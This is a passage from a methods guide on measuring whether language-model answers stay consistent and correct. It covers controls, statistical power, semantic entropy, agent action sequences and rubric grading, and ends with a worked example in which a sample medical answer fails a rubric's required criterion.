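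The GSM-Symbolic benchmark shows how this goes wrong. Its developers wrote 50 variants of each of 100 school mathematics questions, changing the names and numbers. Many models were less accurate on the variants, and the developers concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning ability. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the 25 models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, which made the arithmetic harder. Adjusting for this left a significant change in only four of those eight. The models were all fairly small and are now old, but the flaw in the design would affect any model.

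A safer procedure is to start with one short question and change one feature at a time. The starting question here is: "If the river floods, the foundations are exposed. The river has flooded. Are the foundations exposed?"

| Feature changed | New version |
|---|---|
| Size | The same question, with 20 more rules about the bridge, most of them irrelevant |
| Wording | "Flooding always exposes the foundations, and the river has flooded. Are they exposed?" |
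| Hidden logical structure | "If the river floods, the foundations are exposed. The foundations are not exposed. Has the river flooded?" |
| Answer format | The original question, with a paragraph of advice as the answer instead of one word |

Gu and Chen used the passive voice as a control of this kind because it changes the wording but not the logic. GPT-5.4-mini did far worse on contrapositives than on this control, whereas o4-mini scored only 1.7 percentage points lower on its worst logical reformulation than on the control. Wording can also affect accuracy. *Syntactic Blind Spots* (2025) reports that rephrasing mathematics questions that had complicated sentence structure made models more accurate, although the mathematics stayed the same.

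Answer format has repeatedly misled researchers. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained models to reason in Greek and saw a 3-point loss on commonsense questions across all 12 versions they checked. The models seemed to have forgotten old skills, but when the same questions were put in a more constrained answer format, the loss became a gain of 1.7 points. Format can also be confounded with difficulty. In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026), a small model gave answers that the scoring program could not read in 3–8% of cases at the four easier levels of a mathematics benchmark, and in 18% at the hardest. Marking such answers wrong counts a formatting problem as a mathematical one. The effect of format also varies between models, so a researcher cannot measure it on one and assume it holds for another. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) found that Claude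 Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had almost the same accuracy on hard mathematics, 89.3% and 88.7%, but diverged sharply once their answers had to follow a strict format.

Some answers will change even when the question doesn't, so the test also needs to repeat the original question. When Liu and colleagues did this with Qwen3-Next-80B, its answers differed between two runs of the same problems 2.6% of the time, and between two logically equivalent versions about 19% of the time. Most of the disagreement between versions therefore came from the change of form.

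The changes can also interact. Suppose that changing size, wording, structure and format separately lowers a model's score by 2, 1, 4 and 3 points, but changing all four together lowers it by 25. Most of the drop then comes from the combination, and a method that fixes the effect of any one change may do little on real documents. Testing every combination of the four features takes 16 versions of each question, but six are usually enough to show whether interaction is a problem: the original, the four single changes and the full combination.

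### Choosing the tasks

A good task for the last two steps meets four criteria. The model must not have seen the questions or their answers in training. Experts must be able to grade the answers. Researchers must be able to write related questions whose answers constrain each other. The model must score low enough before the method is applied for an improvement to show.

Forecasting does best on the first criterion, because nobody knows the answers when the model is trained. Related questions are also easy to write. For example, the probability that a law passes by June cannot exceed the probability that it passes by December. Once the outcome is known, forecasts can be scored without a grader. But a forecast is a number, so this is a short-answer task unless experts also grade the reasoning. Outcomes are also noisy, which makes small studies uninformative. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026)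 used 179 forecasting questions to look for signs that language models' biases had spread to human forecasters. It had a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it observed. The paper estimates that about 500 questions would have raised this to 80%, but its standard error implies a number closer to 1,300.

In medical diagnosis, later tests or the course of the illness often reveal the right answer, and doctors can grade the model's explanation. A researcher can write related questions by changing one finding in a case, for example by removing a fever, and asking how the diagnosis should change. Published cases may well be in the training data, so the test needs recent or unpublished ones, which raises privacy problems.

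Legal analysis fits the last step better. Two good lawyers can reach different conclusions from the same facts, but a grader can still use a rubric to check whether each identified the issues and applied the right rules. Related questions are easy to write, for example by asking for advice to the other party or changing the date of a contract. Inventing the facts keeps the cases out of the training data. Experts will disagree about some grades, so at least two should grade a sample of the answers.

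Models probably have the most room to improve on research questions, such as which experiment would best separate two explanations of a result. These questions are also the hardest to grade, since it may take months to show that a proposal is good. Few of them have related questions with clear logical constraints on the answers.

A sensible plan would use both forecasting questions, where outcomes check the answers, and legal problems based on invented facts, where the answers are open-ended. A pilot should measure headroom, or how much room models have to improve, on both tasks, because open-ended tasks are not always harder. In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025), average accuracy was 62.4% on well-structured problems, 57.5% on ill-structured ones and 51.7% on those in between. Headroom also affects how to compare gains. In *Reasoning Concentrates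 Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) withdrew a threefold difference that vanished after correcting for headroom.

### Choosing what the method has to beat

The obvious comparison is with the untouched model. A method that does no better than that model has not helped, but if it does better, the comparison doesn't show why, and two other explanations are always possible.

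One alternative explanation for an improvement is that the model learned something useful from the data and would have learned it without any special treatment of consistency. To test this, researchers can fine-tune a copy of the same model in the ordinary way, on the same data and for the same number of steps. This control would show whether the benefit comes from extra facts or practice with the question format. Kirouane and Petrocheilos used a stricter control when they trained a model by reinforcement learning to end its answers with a requested final line. They trained another copy with random rewards. Genuine rewards cut the share of answers missing that line from 24% to 2.5%, while random rewards made no difference, so further training alone could not explain the improvement.

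The other explanation is extra computation at answering time. Many consistency methods have the model draft several answers, compare them or reason for longer, and any of these might help without the method's particular logic. In Calanzone and colleagues' results on BeliefBank, prompting Llama-2-7B to reason step by step, without further training, raised its average score nearly half as much as training with the logical loss did.

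The comparison model should get the same computing budget as the method being tested, counting every component, and use it for something simple such as longer reasoning or a majority vote. On BeliefBank, ConCoRD took 3,669 seconds, including its inference model and solver, while the model trained with the logical loss took 2,405. If ConCoRD had scored slightly higher, the extra time might have been the reason.

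More complex methods may need more controls. For example, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the training prompts and the reward separately in *Where and What to Reward*. The comparison is cleanest when a method can be switched on and off within one model, as Althoubi did with a reasoning mode.

### Scoring what the model leaves out

A model may contradict itself less because it says less, and neither its consistency score nor its accuracy on only the questions it answered would reveal this.

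In a hypothetical test of 300 legal questions, a model answers 180 correctly and 105 wrongly, and refuses 15. After training for consistency, it answers 165 correctly and 60 wrongly, and refuses 75. Its accuracy on the questions it answered has risen from 63% to 73%, and it will almost certainly contradict itself less because it makes fewer claims. But the share of all 300 questions it answers correctly has fallen from 60% to 55%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how harmful a wrong answer is, so readers need all three counts to judge it.

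Vague answers are harder to count than refusals because they resemble substantive answers. One workable measure is the number of specific claims in each response that could turn out to be false. For example, "The lease probably ended in March, so the tenant owes nothing for April" contains two such claims, while "The position will depend on the terms of the lease" contains none. Researchers should hide which system wrote each response from the people or programs counting the claims.

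Consistency needs its own score as well. For repeated runs, Rabanser and colleagues use a formula that depends only on how evenly successes and failures are mixed. If a system succeeds in a share $\hat p$ of its runs at a task, its consistency on that task is

$$(2\hat p - 1)^2.$$

Four successes in five runs give a consistency score of 0.36. Either five successes or five failures give a score of 1, so the score means little without the success rate.

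It helps to set minimum standards for several scores at once. *What to Admit and How to Present* (2026), a study of memory in AI agents, required in advance that a method reduce harm by at least 10 percentage points without lowering task accuracy by more than 3. A test of carry-over could require a gain in correctness and limit any rise in refusals or vagueness.

### How many questions are enough

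Suppose a model gets 180 of 300 questions right without a consistency method and 189 right with one. The 3-point gain, from 60% to 63%, may be due to the method, but it might also be luck, since another 300 questions would have given a slightly different result.

Both systems answered the same questions, so the analysis should compare them question by question, as Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends. Score each question 1 if only the method's answer was right, −1 if only the untouched model's was right, and 0 if both were right or both wrong. Say that the method corrected 18 answers and spoiled 9. The average difference is 9/300 = 0.03, and the standard deviation of the differences, $s_d$, is 0.30. The standard error, which measures how much the average would vary from one set of 300 questions to another, is

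$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}} = \frac{0.30}{\sqrt{300}} \approx 0.017.$$

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, from −0.4 to 6.4 points. It includes zero, so the data are compatible with no gain. We can also see this from the 27 questions that only one system answered correctly. They split 18 to 9, and 27 tosses of a fair coin split at least that unevenly about 12% of the time.

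Pairing the scores by question greatly reduces the standard error. If we treated the two averages as independent, the standard error would be about 0.040, because some questions are hard for both systems and that variation would count as noise.

To find out how many questions the test needed, we choose the smallest gain worth detecting, $\delta$, and the chance we want of detecting it, known as the power. For 80% power and a 5% risk of a false alarm, the formula is

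$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, s_d^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.09}{0.0009} = 784.$$

With 300 questions, a test has only about a 41% chance of detecting a true gain of 3 points, and the gain would have to be almost 5 points for that chance to reach 80%. These figures are realistic. Miller's example assumes slightly more variation and requires 969 questions. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 0.309 for the paired differences in a pilot that tested models on code editing.

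### Questions, not samples

Asking each question several times makes its score more precise but does not add new questions. Treating five samples of each of the 300 questions as 1,500 independent observations with the same spread would shrink the standard error to 0.008 and give an interval of 1.5 to 4.5 points. The gain would then look real even though the evidence still came from the same 300 questions.

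This mistake can change a conclusion. In *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026), three language models reviewed the same set of code changes. Counting every review separately gave a p-value of 0.044 in the pilot data. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no effect, and a value under 0.05 conventionally counts as significant. Grouping the reviews of each code change together raised the p-value to 0.19.

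The same applies to paraphrases, negations and other related questions. If a test has 300 basic questions with four versions of each, the effective sample size is nearer 300 than 1,200. The simplest remedy is to average the differences within each family of questions and analyze those averages. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) instead estimates the uncertainty by drawing whole questions at random, with all their paraphrases.

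Repeated sampling still helps, up to a point. In one of Miller's examples with 198 questions, going from one sample per question to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. By the same formula, unlimited samples would reduce it only to 6.6, and reducing it further would require more questions. Miller also warns against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because that changes the behaviour being tested.

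Training adds another source of chance variation. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one model three times with identical data and settings, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting values of the added parameters and the order of the examples. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a spread of 7.7 points, which was larger than any of the effects of data or training recipe they had been interpreting. They calculated that detecting a difference of 3.2 points with 90% power would take about 40 training runs of each kind. Three runs give only a rough idea of the variation, and other models may be more stable. Still, testing one trained model on 784 questions can show only that this particular copy improved. Supporting a claim about the method requires several training runs, and just as many for the ordinary fine-tuning control.

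### Fixing the analysis in advance

A study with four tasks and five scores per task makes 20 comparisons. If the method had no effect and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 64% chance of at least one significant result at the 0.05 level. Holm's procedure corrects for this. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, applies Holm's procedure to comparisons between every pair of models, and *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends Miller's paired analysis to a single test of whether any of several systems differ.

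Correcting for multiple comparisons means a test needs more questions to detect the same effect. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which compared 37 models, correction raised the smallest effect detectable with 100 observations from 0.28 to 0.48 standard deviations. In the example above, correcting for five comparisons would raise the number of questions from 784 to about 1,170 if the gain had to pass the strictest threshold. A study needs fewer questions if it names one main comparison beforehand, such as correctness on the legal questions against the fine-tuned control, and treats everything else as exploratory.

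Written predictions also stop researchers from explaining any outcome as a success. Althoubi recorded 16 numerical predictions before running the analyses. Five failed, and he had to rewrite or withdraw a claim because of three of them. The plan itself also needs checking. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) had committed to a p-value below 0.05 from a test on five pairs, but the smallest p-value such a test can produce is 0.0625, so no result could have met the rule. Running the planned analysis on made-up data would have revealed the problem in minutes. Researchers can also run the analysis on two sets of answers from the same untouched model, where any effect it finds must be false.

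To test a prediction that correctness will not change, researchers need to define how small a difference counts as no change. The interval from −0.4 to 6.4 points does not show that correctness stayed flat, because it includes a large improvement as well as zero. Researchers might decide in advance to call a score flat only if the whole 95% interval for its change lies within 3 points of zero. With the same standard deviation of 0.30 and no true difference, they would need about 1,050 questions for an 80% chance of showing this. More questions would not remove the judge's systematic errors, which can create or hide a difference of a few points.

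### Reading the results

The table uses "flat" in this strict sense. Correctness is the share of all questions answered correctly, with refusals counted as failures.

| Result on the new task | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Consistency and correctness up against every comparison, refusals and vagueness flat | Carry-over to this task, at this step |
| Consistency and correctness up, but ordinary fine-tuning does as well | The data helped; the consistency method added nothing detectable |
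| Consistency and correctness up, but equal computation does as well | Extra computation explains the gain, and a simpler method would do |
| Consistency up, correctness flat | The answers agree more often but are no more often right; agreement has become a weaker sign of correctness |
| Consistency up, correctness down | The method is spreading errors from some answers to others |
| Consistency up, correctness flat or down, refusals or vagueness up | The model avoids contradiction by committing itself less |
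| Consistency flat, correctness up | The model improved for some other reason, such as new knowledge or better formatting |
| Consistency up on the structured data, both scores flat on the new task | No carry-over to this task, provided there was headroom |
| A wide interval that includes both zero and a useful gain | No conclusion; the test needs more questions or more training runs |

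## Measuring whether free-form answers agree

Two reports on a footbridge will almost never have the same wording, even if they recommend the same repair. Measuring repeat or paraphrase consistency on such answers takes five steps:

1. Write several versions of the question and check that they ask the same thing.
2. Sample several answers to each version.
3. Extract the part to compare from each answer, such as its conclusion or its separate claims.
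4. Decide which answers match.
5. Turn the matches into a score.

An error at any step can make a model seem more or less consistent than it is.

### Versions that ask the same thing

Two versions of a question are equivalent only if every right answer to one is also a right answer to the other. "What is most likely to go wrong with this footbridge?" and "What is the greatest danger to this footbridge?" are not equivalent. A loose handrail may be the most likely fault and a flood the greatest danger, so a model can give both answers without contradicting itself. Ideally, two people check each version against the original before they see any of the model's answers.

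The original question may be ambiguous. Azizi (2026), in *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, gives the example of "What is the capital of South Africa?", which has three correct answers because the branches of government sit in different cities. Azizi's method rewrites a question in several ways, samples answers to each version, and separates disagreement between versions from disagreement within a version. If each rewrite specifies which capital it means, disagreement between versions comes from the question's ambiguity, and disagreement within a version comes from the model's lack of knowledge. But if a rewrite leaves the ambiguity in place, a model that answers "Pretoria" once and "Cape Town" the next time will appear to lack knowledge even though both answers are correct.

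### Deciding which answers match

Whole reports rarely match, so researchers have to choose which parts should match. For the footbridge, these could be the most serious risk and the first repair. They should choose these parts before sampling answers, because someone who has already seen the answers can usually find a level of detail at which they agree.

There are three common ways to compare the extracted parts. The first is two-way entailment, under which two answers match if each implies the other. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses this method. An entailment model, like the one in ConCoRD, can do the check, but the comparison has to include the question. "Paris" by itself entails nothing about France, but as an answer to "What is the capital of France?" it means the same as "The capital of France is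 Paris." The second way is to use an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. The third is to ask a judge whether two answers mean the same thing.

*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) tested entailment and embeddings on simple factual questions and found serious errors in both. The table shows the average similarity over 1,000 pairs of each kind, where 1 means identical.

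| Tool | Kind of pair | Similarity | Same answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding model | A correct answer and a copy with the key fact changed | 0.91 | No |
| A language model's internal states | "Paris is the capital." / "Madrid is the capital." | 0.87 | No |
| Entailment model | "It is Paris." / "The capital city of France is indeed Paris." | 0.29 | Yes |
| Entailment model | "The capital of France is Paris." / "Paris" | 0.27 | Yes |

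Hoche and colleagues then trained an embedding model that reads the question along with each answer. They tested it with several uncertainty scores, including semantic entropy (explained below). Changing only the matching tool raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.61 to 0.73. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. But they trained the model on the assumption that all correct answers to a question mean the same thing. This holds for questions about capital cities but not for questions asking for advice about a footbridge.

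Judges may do better, at least on short answers. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites audits in which judges correctly grouped about 94% of answers to short factual questions. Most errors came from putting wordy refusals in separate groups. Long reports are probably harder to group.

The best tool also depends on the content. *Functional Entropy* (2026) grouped programs written by language models. For more than 80% of the Python and SQL prompts, an entailment model put all the programs in one group, which made the models look perfectly consistent even when some of the code was wrong. Grouping the programs by what they did produced a much wider range of results.

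Grouping also assumes that matching is transitive, meaning that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. This often fails. Suppose answer A says the north pier is most at risk from floods, B says floods threaten at least one pier, and C says the south pier is most at risk. For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues use a loose rule under which two answers match if at least one entails the other and they don't contradict each other. By this rule B matches both A and C, but A and C contradict each other. Their algorithm compares each new answer only with the first member of each existing group, so if B comes first, all three end up in one group, and if A comes first, C ends up alone. Shuffling the answers and grouping them again shows how much the order matters.

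The strict two-way rule avoids this problem in principle, but it separates answers that differ only in how much detail they give. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, some answers dated the launch of a digital television service to 1998 and others to 1 October 1998. The algorithm put them in different groups, so the model looked uncertain even though its answers were compatible.

### From matches to a score

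Suppose a model gives ten answers when asked what is most likely to go wrong with the footbridge. Six are that floods will wash the soil from under the foundations, three are that the welds will crack, and one is that the bolts will come loose.

Pairwise agreement is the share of all answer pairs that match. The six flood answers form 15 matching pairs and the three weld answers form 3, so the score is 18/45 = 0.40. The score is also an estimate of the chance that two new answers would agree. Researchers can calculate it from the verdicts on the pairs without grouping the answers, so it does not depend on the order of the answers.

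Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues developed, measures how widely the answers spread over the groups. If $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$, then

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c = -(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.90 \text{ nats},$$

where a nat is the unit that results from using natural logarithms. The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers matched and $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$ if no two did. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) divides by this maximum, which gives 0.39 here, so that scores based on different numbers of samples are easier to compare. Farquhar and colleagues' main version weights each answer by the probability the model assigned to it, but simply counting the answers worked about as well.

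Semantic entropy predicted which answers were wrong with an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and question sets, compared with 0.69 for entropy calculated from the exact wording. The answers were one sentence long. Semantic entropy cannot detect an error that a model makes every time, because the entropy is then zero.

A third score, the chance that all $k$ runs succeed, also requires knowing which answers are right. If $c$ of $n$ answers are right, the estimate is

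$$\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

If the flood answers are right and the others wrong, the chance that three runs all succeed is 20/120, or 0.17, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.97. If only the weld answers are right, the chance that all three succeed drops to 1/120, but pairwise agreement and entropy don't change.

The all-runs score can be far below ordinary accuracy. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) cites results for GPT-4o on τ-bench, which simulates customer service. The model succeeded in 60% of single runs but succeeded in all eight runs on only 25% of tasks. If every run of every task had an independent 60% chance of success, that figure would be less than 2%, so the model must have handled some tasks dependably and failed others most of the time.

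Ten answers give only a rough score for any one question. When six of ten agree, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 0.31 to 0.83. Rare answers are also easy to miss, since a sample of ten has a 60% chance of not including an answer that the model gives 5% of the time.

Measuring paraphrase consistency requires one more comparison. Suppose five of the ten answers came from one wording of the question and five from another. The table shows two ways this could have happened.

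| Answers to wording 1 | Answers to wording 2 | Agreement within wordings | Agreement between wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 floods | 1 floods, 3 welds, 1 bolts | 13/20 = 0.65 | 5/25 = 0.20 |
| 3 floods, 1 welds, 1 bolts | 3 floods, 2 welds | 7/20 = 0.35 | 11/25 = 0.44 |

Overall agreement is 0.40 in both cases, but the wording clearly affects the answer only in the first. In the second, answers to different wordings agree about as often as repeated answers to the same wording, so the disagreement is ordinary variation between runs. A paper that reports only the overall figure cannot show whether a method made the model less sensitive to wording or just less random.

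### Answers that contain many claims

Comparing only the conclusions of two long reports ignores most of their content, but the rest is hard to compare because the reports may cover different points. Farquhar and colleagues had this problem with biographies written by GPT-4. When they asked the model to write a sentence again, it might describe the person's family one time and profession the next. They therefore split each biography into claims and, for each claim, had a model write six questions that the claim could answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three times, and they calculated the entropy over these answers and the original claim.

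The method identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. But the test covered only 150 claims about 21 people, and the method takes a lot of computation, since a typical biography had seven claims and required about 126 new answers. *IUQ* (2026) also questions a model about its claims, and measures uncertainty from the probabilities of the words in the model's short replies.

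A simpler method compares each claim with complete new answers to the original prompt. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, score a claim by the average probability that these answers entail it. This method detected false claims as well as or better than more complex methods. Scoring individual claims generally worked better than scoring whole sentences.

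Counting entailment can penalise answers that differ without contradicting each other, though. If one report says that the welds may crack and another does not mention welds, an entailment model might assign a probability of 0.05 to entailment, 0.05 to contradiction and 0.90 to neither. The entailment score is then 0.05, although the reports are compatible. Bouchard and colleagues also test a score equal to one minus the probability of contradiction, which would be 0.95 here. The entailment score makes sense for spotting invented facts, because a claim that appears in only one answer out of ten is suspicious, but the contradiction-based score is closer to what an engineer would mean by consistent advice.

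The weakness of the second score is that vague answers do well on it, because they contradict almost nothing. The loose matching rule for groups has the same weakness, because a specific answer often entails a vague one.

One solution is to classify each pair of answers as the same, compatible or contradictory. The right category depends on the question. Floods and cracked welds are compatible answers if the engineer asked for *a* risk to the footbridge, but contradictory if she asked for the *greatest* risk. Reporting the share of pairs in each category, along with the number of specific claims per answer, makes it harder for variety or vagueness to distort the result.

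None of these scores measures contradictions inside a single answer. To find those, researchers have to compare the answer's claims with one another. A report with 30 claims has 435 pairs, so a tool that wrongly flags 1% of compatible pairs would raise about four false alarms per report. Someone therefore needs to check what it flags. Splitting the text into claims can also create apparent contradictions by dropping a condition such as "if the river floods". Comparing pairs can also miss contradictions that involve more than two claims. For example, a report could make three claims that can't all be true, even though any two of them can: the repair must be finished before the floods, the floods start in November, and the repair can wait until spring.

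### Agents that take different routes

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser, over a series of steps. Two runs may reach the same result through different actions, so outcomes and actions need separate scores. Of the twelve metrics that Rabanser and colleagues propose, four measure consistency: one for outcomes, two for actions, and one for how much time and money each run uses. The first action score compares how often each type of action occurs, and the second compares their order. If one run is "search, open, search, answer" and another is "search, search, open, answer", the first score is 1 because each action occurs equally often in both runs. The second is 0.5 because turning one sequence into the other requires changing two of the four steps.

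The other eight metrics cover robustness to technical faults and rewording, how well an agent's stated confidence predicts its success, and safety. The rewording metric is accuracy on paraphrased instructions divided by accuracy on the originals, with a maximum of 1. It doesn't measure paraphrase consistency as defined here, because an agent that solves 60% of tasks with each wording gets a perfect score even if the two sets of solved tasks differ.

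Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task. Overall reliability, which they define to exclude accuracy, improved only slightly over those 24 months. It rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, a set of research tasks that involve web pages and files. The researchers suggest that τ-bench's more structured tasks may make consistent behaviour easier. GAIA's tasks have short answers that a program can check, so although the researchers call it "open-ended", the result is weak evidence about long written advice.

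The agents tended to choose the same types of action in each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can find more ways to solve a task. Solving a task in different ways is not always a fault. An agent that reads the bridge survey before the drawings in one run and after them in the next may be equally dependable in both. Rabanser and colleagues allow users to leave the action scores out.

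Mehta tested whether a model is more likely to answer a question wrongly when its actions vary between runs. Four models each answered 200 HotpotQA questions ten times. These questions require combining facts from several documents. On average, ten runs of the same question produced between 2.3 and 4.2 different sequences of actions, depending on the model. Accuracy was much higher on questions where a model used at most two sequences than on those where it used four or more.

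| Model | Accuracy, at most 2 sequences | Accuracy, 4 or more | Gap, all questions | Gap, easy questions | Correlation after allowing for difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 41.2% | 45.3 points | 16.5 points | −0.49 |
| GPT-5 | 85.9% | 53.1% | 32.8 points | 6.8 points | −0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% | 60.3% | 26.1 points | −0.5 points | 0.01 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.3% | 64.7% | 17.6 points | 11.2 points | −0.16 |

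Much of the gap comes from difficulty. Hard questions lead to both more wandering and more errors, so the two would be correlated even if neither affected the other. Among the 132 easy questions, the gap shrinks for every model and disappears for Claude. The last column shows the correlation between the number of sequences and accuracy after controlling for difficulty, which is strong only for Gemini. Mehta's summary that the link "survives controls for task difficulty" is therefore too broad. However, the measure of difficulty includes each model's own accuracy, so controlling for it may also remove some of a real link.

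Matching errors affected this study too. About 30% of the consistent answers marked wrong differed from the key only in form, such as "Pasek and Paul" instead of "Pasek & Paul". Under this scoring, three of the four models seemed to do worse on hard questions when they were consistent. Under a more lenient rule, all four models were 9 to 16 points more accurate when they were consistent.

A smaller experiment in the same study suggests that making actions more consistent does not by itself make answers more accurate. On 20 questions, lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 reduced Claude's average number of action sequences from 1.7 to 1.0 and Gemini's from 2.2 to 1.0, but accuracy stayed at 85% for Claude and 75% for Gemini.

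### Agreement among rankings of solutions

Sampled solutions can all reach the same answer through unsound reasoning. Chaudhury, Wang and colleagues try to detect this by having a model rank its own solutions (*Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty*, 2026). The model writes five solutions to a problem, then picks the better one in each of four pairs, which are chosen at random so that they connect all five solutions. An algorithm turns these judgments into a ranking. The model then repeats the comparisons with new pairs, for five rankings in total. If a different solution comes first each time, the model's preferences are unstable, even if all five solutions give the same answer.

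Chaudhury and colleagues combined these rankings with the entropy of the final answers and tested whether the combination was better at identifying questions a model answers dependably. Their main score is roughly the average accuracy on the remaining questions as a system drops those it is least certain about. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the combination raised this score by 0.004 to 0.035, depending on the model. The largest gains, 0.12 and 0.13, came from weaker models on competition sets with only 30 or 40 problems. The judgments did carry information, because replacing them with random ones made the rankings much worse at detecting unreliable answers.

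On HotpotQA, the rankings lowered the score for the two strongest models, from 0.84 to 0.74 in the case of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The solutions to these questions were so similar that the model had little basis for preferring one over another. Rankings therefore seem to add information when solutions differ in the quality of their reasoning, as they often do in mathematics, and to add noise when they differ only in style. Chaudhury and colleagues tested only short answers. Longer answers, such as two reports on a footbridge, may differ greatly and be equally good, so an unstable ranking would not mean that either was wrong.

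## Scoring the correctness of open-ended answers

A test of whether consistency methods carry over to open-ended reasoning has to score correctness separately from consistency. Exact matching against an answer key rejects correct free-text answers that are worded differently. Suppose the key to a question about a footbridge reads "The north pier is at risk from floods". The answer "High water will wash away the soil under the northern support" is right but shares almost no words with the key. The answer "The north pier is not at risk from floods" is wrong but differs from the key by only one word. Partial credit for shared words, which Mitchell and colleagues used on questions typed into Google, would score the wrong answer higher than the right one.

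### Matching to a reference answer

The simplest alternative keeps the answer key but has a judge read the question and decide whether the model's answer reaches the same conclusion as an expert's reference answer. This suits questions with one right conclusion that can be worded many ways, such as questions about a diagnosis that a biopsy later confirmed. It doesn't test the reasoning, and it marks good answers wrong when their conclusions differ from the reference.

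Marking acceptable answers wrong can make a consistency method look better than it is. Suppose floods, cracked welds and rusting bolts are equally defensible answers to a question about the footbridge, but the reference answer includes only floods. If 60% of a model's answers are floods and 20% are each of the others, the model scores 60%. Majority voting would return "floods" every time and raise the score to 100% without improving the answers. If the reference included only cracked welds, voting would lower the score from 20% to zero. Adding more references helps only with answers that someone thought of in advance.

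### Writing a rubric

A rubric lists properties that a good answer should have, so answers with different conclusions can all earn full marks. It suits tasks where many answers are acceptable but experts can say what a good one must contain. A rubric does not measure anything its author leaves out, and some qualities, such as whether an argument is coherent, are hard to write criteria for.

Each criterion should cover one thing and make sense to a grader who sees no other criterion. "Identifies the main risk and recommends a suitable repair" combines two things, and a grader without engineering training couldn't tell which repairs are suitable. It works better as two criteria: "States that floods could expose the foundations of the north pier" and "Recommends a repair that would protect the north pier from floods, such as placing rock around its base".

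An answer should fail if it misses a required criterion or makes a disqualifying error, however good the rest of it is. On the legal benchmark Harvey LAB-AA, for example, a material factual error such as an invented citation reduces a submission's score to zero on the main measure, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

The other criteria need weights that reflect how much each matters to the reader. Overlapping criteria distort these weights. For example, if three criteria reward mentioning floods, a single mention counts three times. A rubric that only awards points also favours long answers, because an answer that lists every conceivable danger will meet most of the criteria. Penalties for false claims reduce this advantage, as does a criterion that requires the answer to identify the greatest danger.

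Models will also give good answers that the author did not foresee. A model might suggest closing the footbridge whenever the river rises, which would keep people safe without any repair. Graders need a rule for such cases before they start. They could flag the answer for a second expert, who would decide, without knowing which system wrote it, whether it achieves the criterion's purpose. If the expert accepts it, the criterion should be revised and applied to every answer, including those already graded. Otherwise the change would favour the system whose answer led to it.

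Splitting a rubric into separate criteria can make automated grading less accurate. The research organisation RAND compared several ways of setting up a judge and found that a single rubric worked best, reducing grading error by 9 to 25 percentage points. Methods that graded each criterion separately consistently did worse. It may be best to write the criteria separately but show them to the judge together, which a small pilot can test.

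### One answer, two totals

Suppose someone asks a model: "My mother is 74 and takes warfarin. She fell and hit her head an hour ago but feels fine. What should I do?" Warfarin slows blood clotting, so a small bleed inside the skull can become fatal even if she feels well at first, and she should go to hospital straight away. The model answers:

> She is probably fine if she feels well, but warfarin makes bleeding more likely. Someone should stay with her for the next 24 hours. She should go to the emergency department if she vomits, becomes confused or has a bad headache. She shouldn't take ibuprofen or aspirin.

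Two rubrics with the same criteria and weights give this answer very different scores.

| Criterion | Met? | Rubric A | Rubric B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to take her to hospital now | No | 0 of 5 | Required, so the total is 0 |
| Says that warfarin makes bleeding more likely | Yes | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Names at least two warning signs | Yes | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Warns against ibuprofen and aspirin | Yes | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
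| Says that someone should stay with her | Yes | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| **Total** | | **15 of 20** | **0 of 20** |

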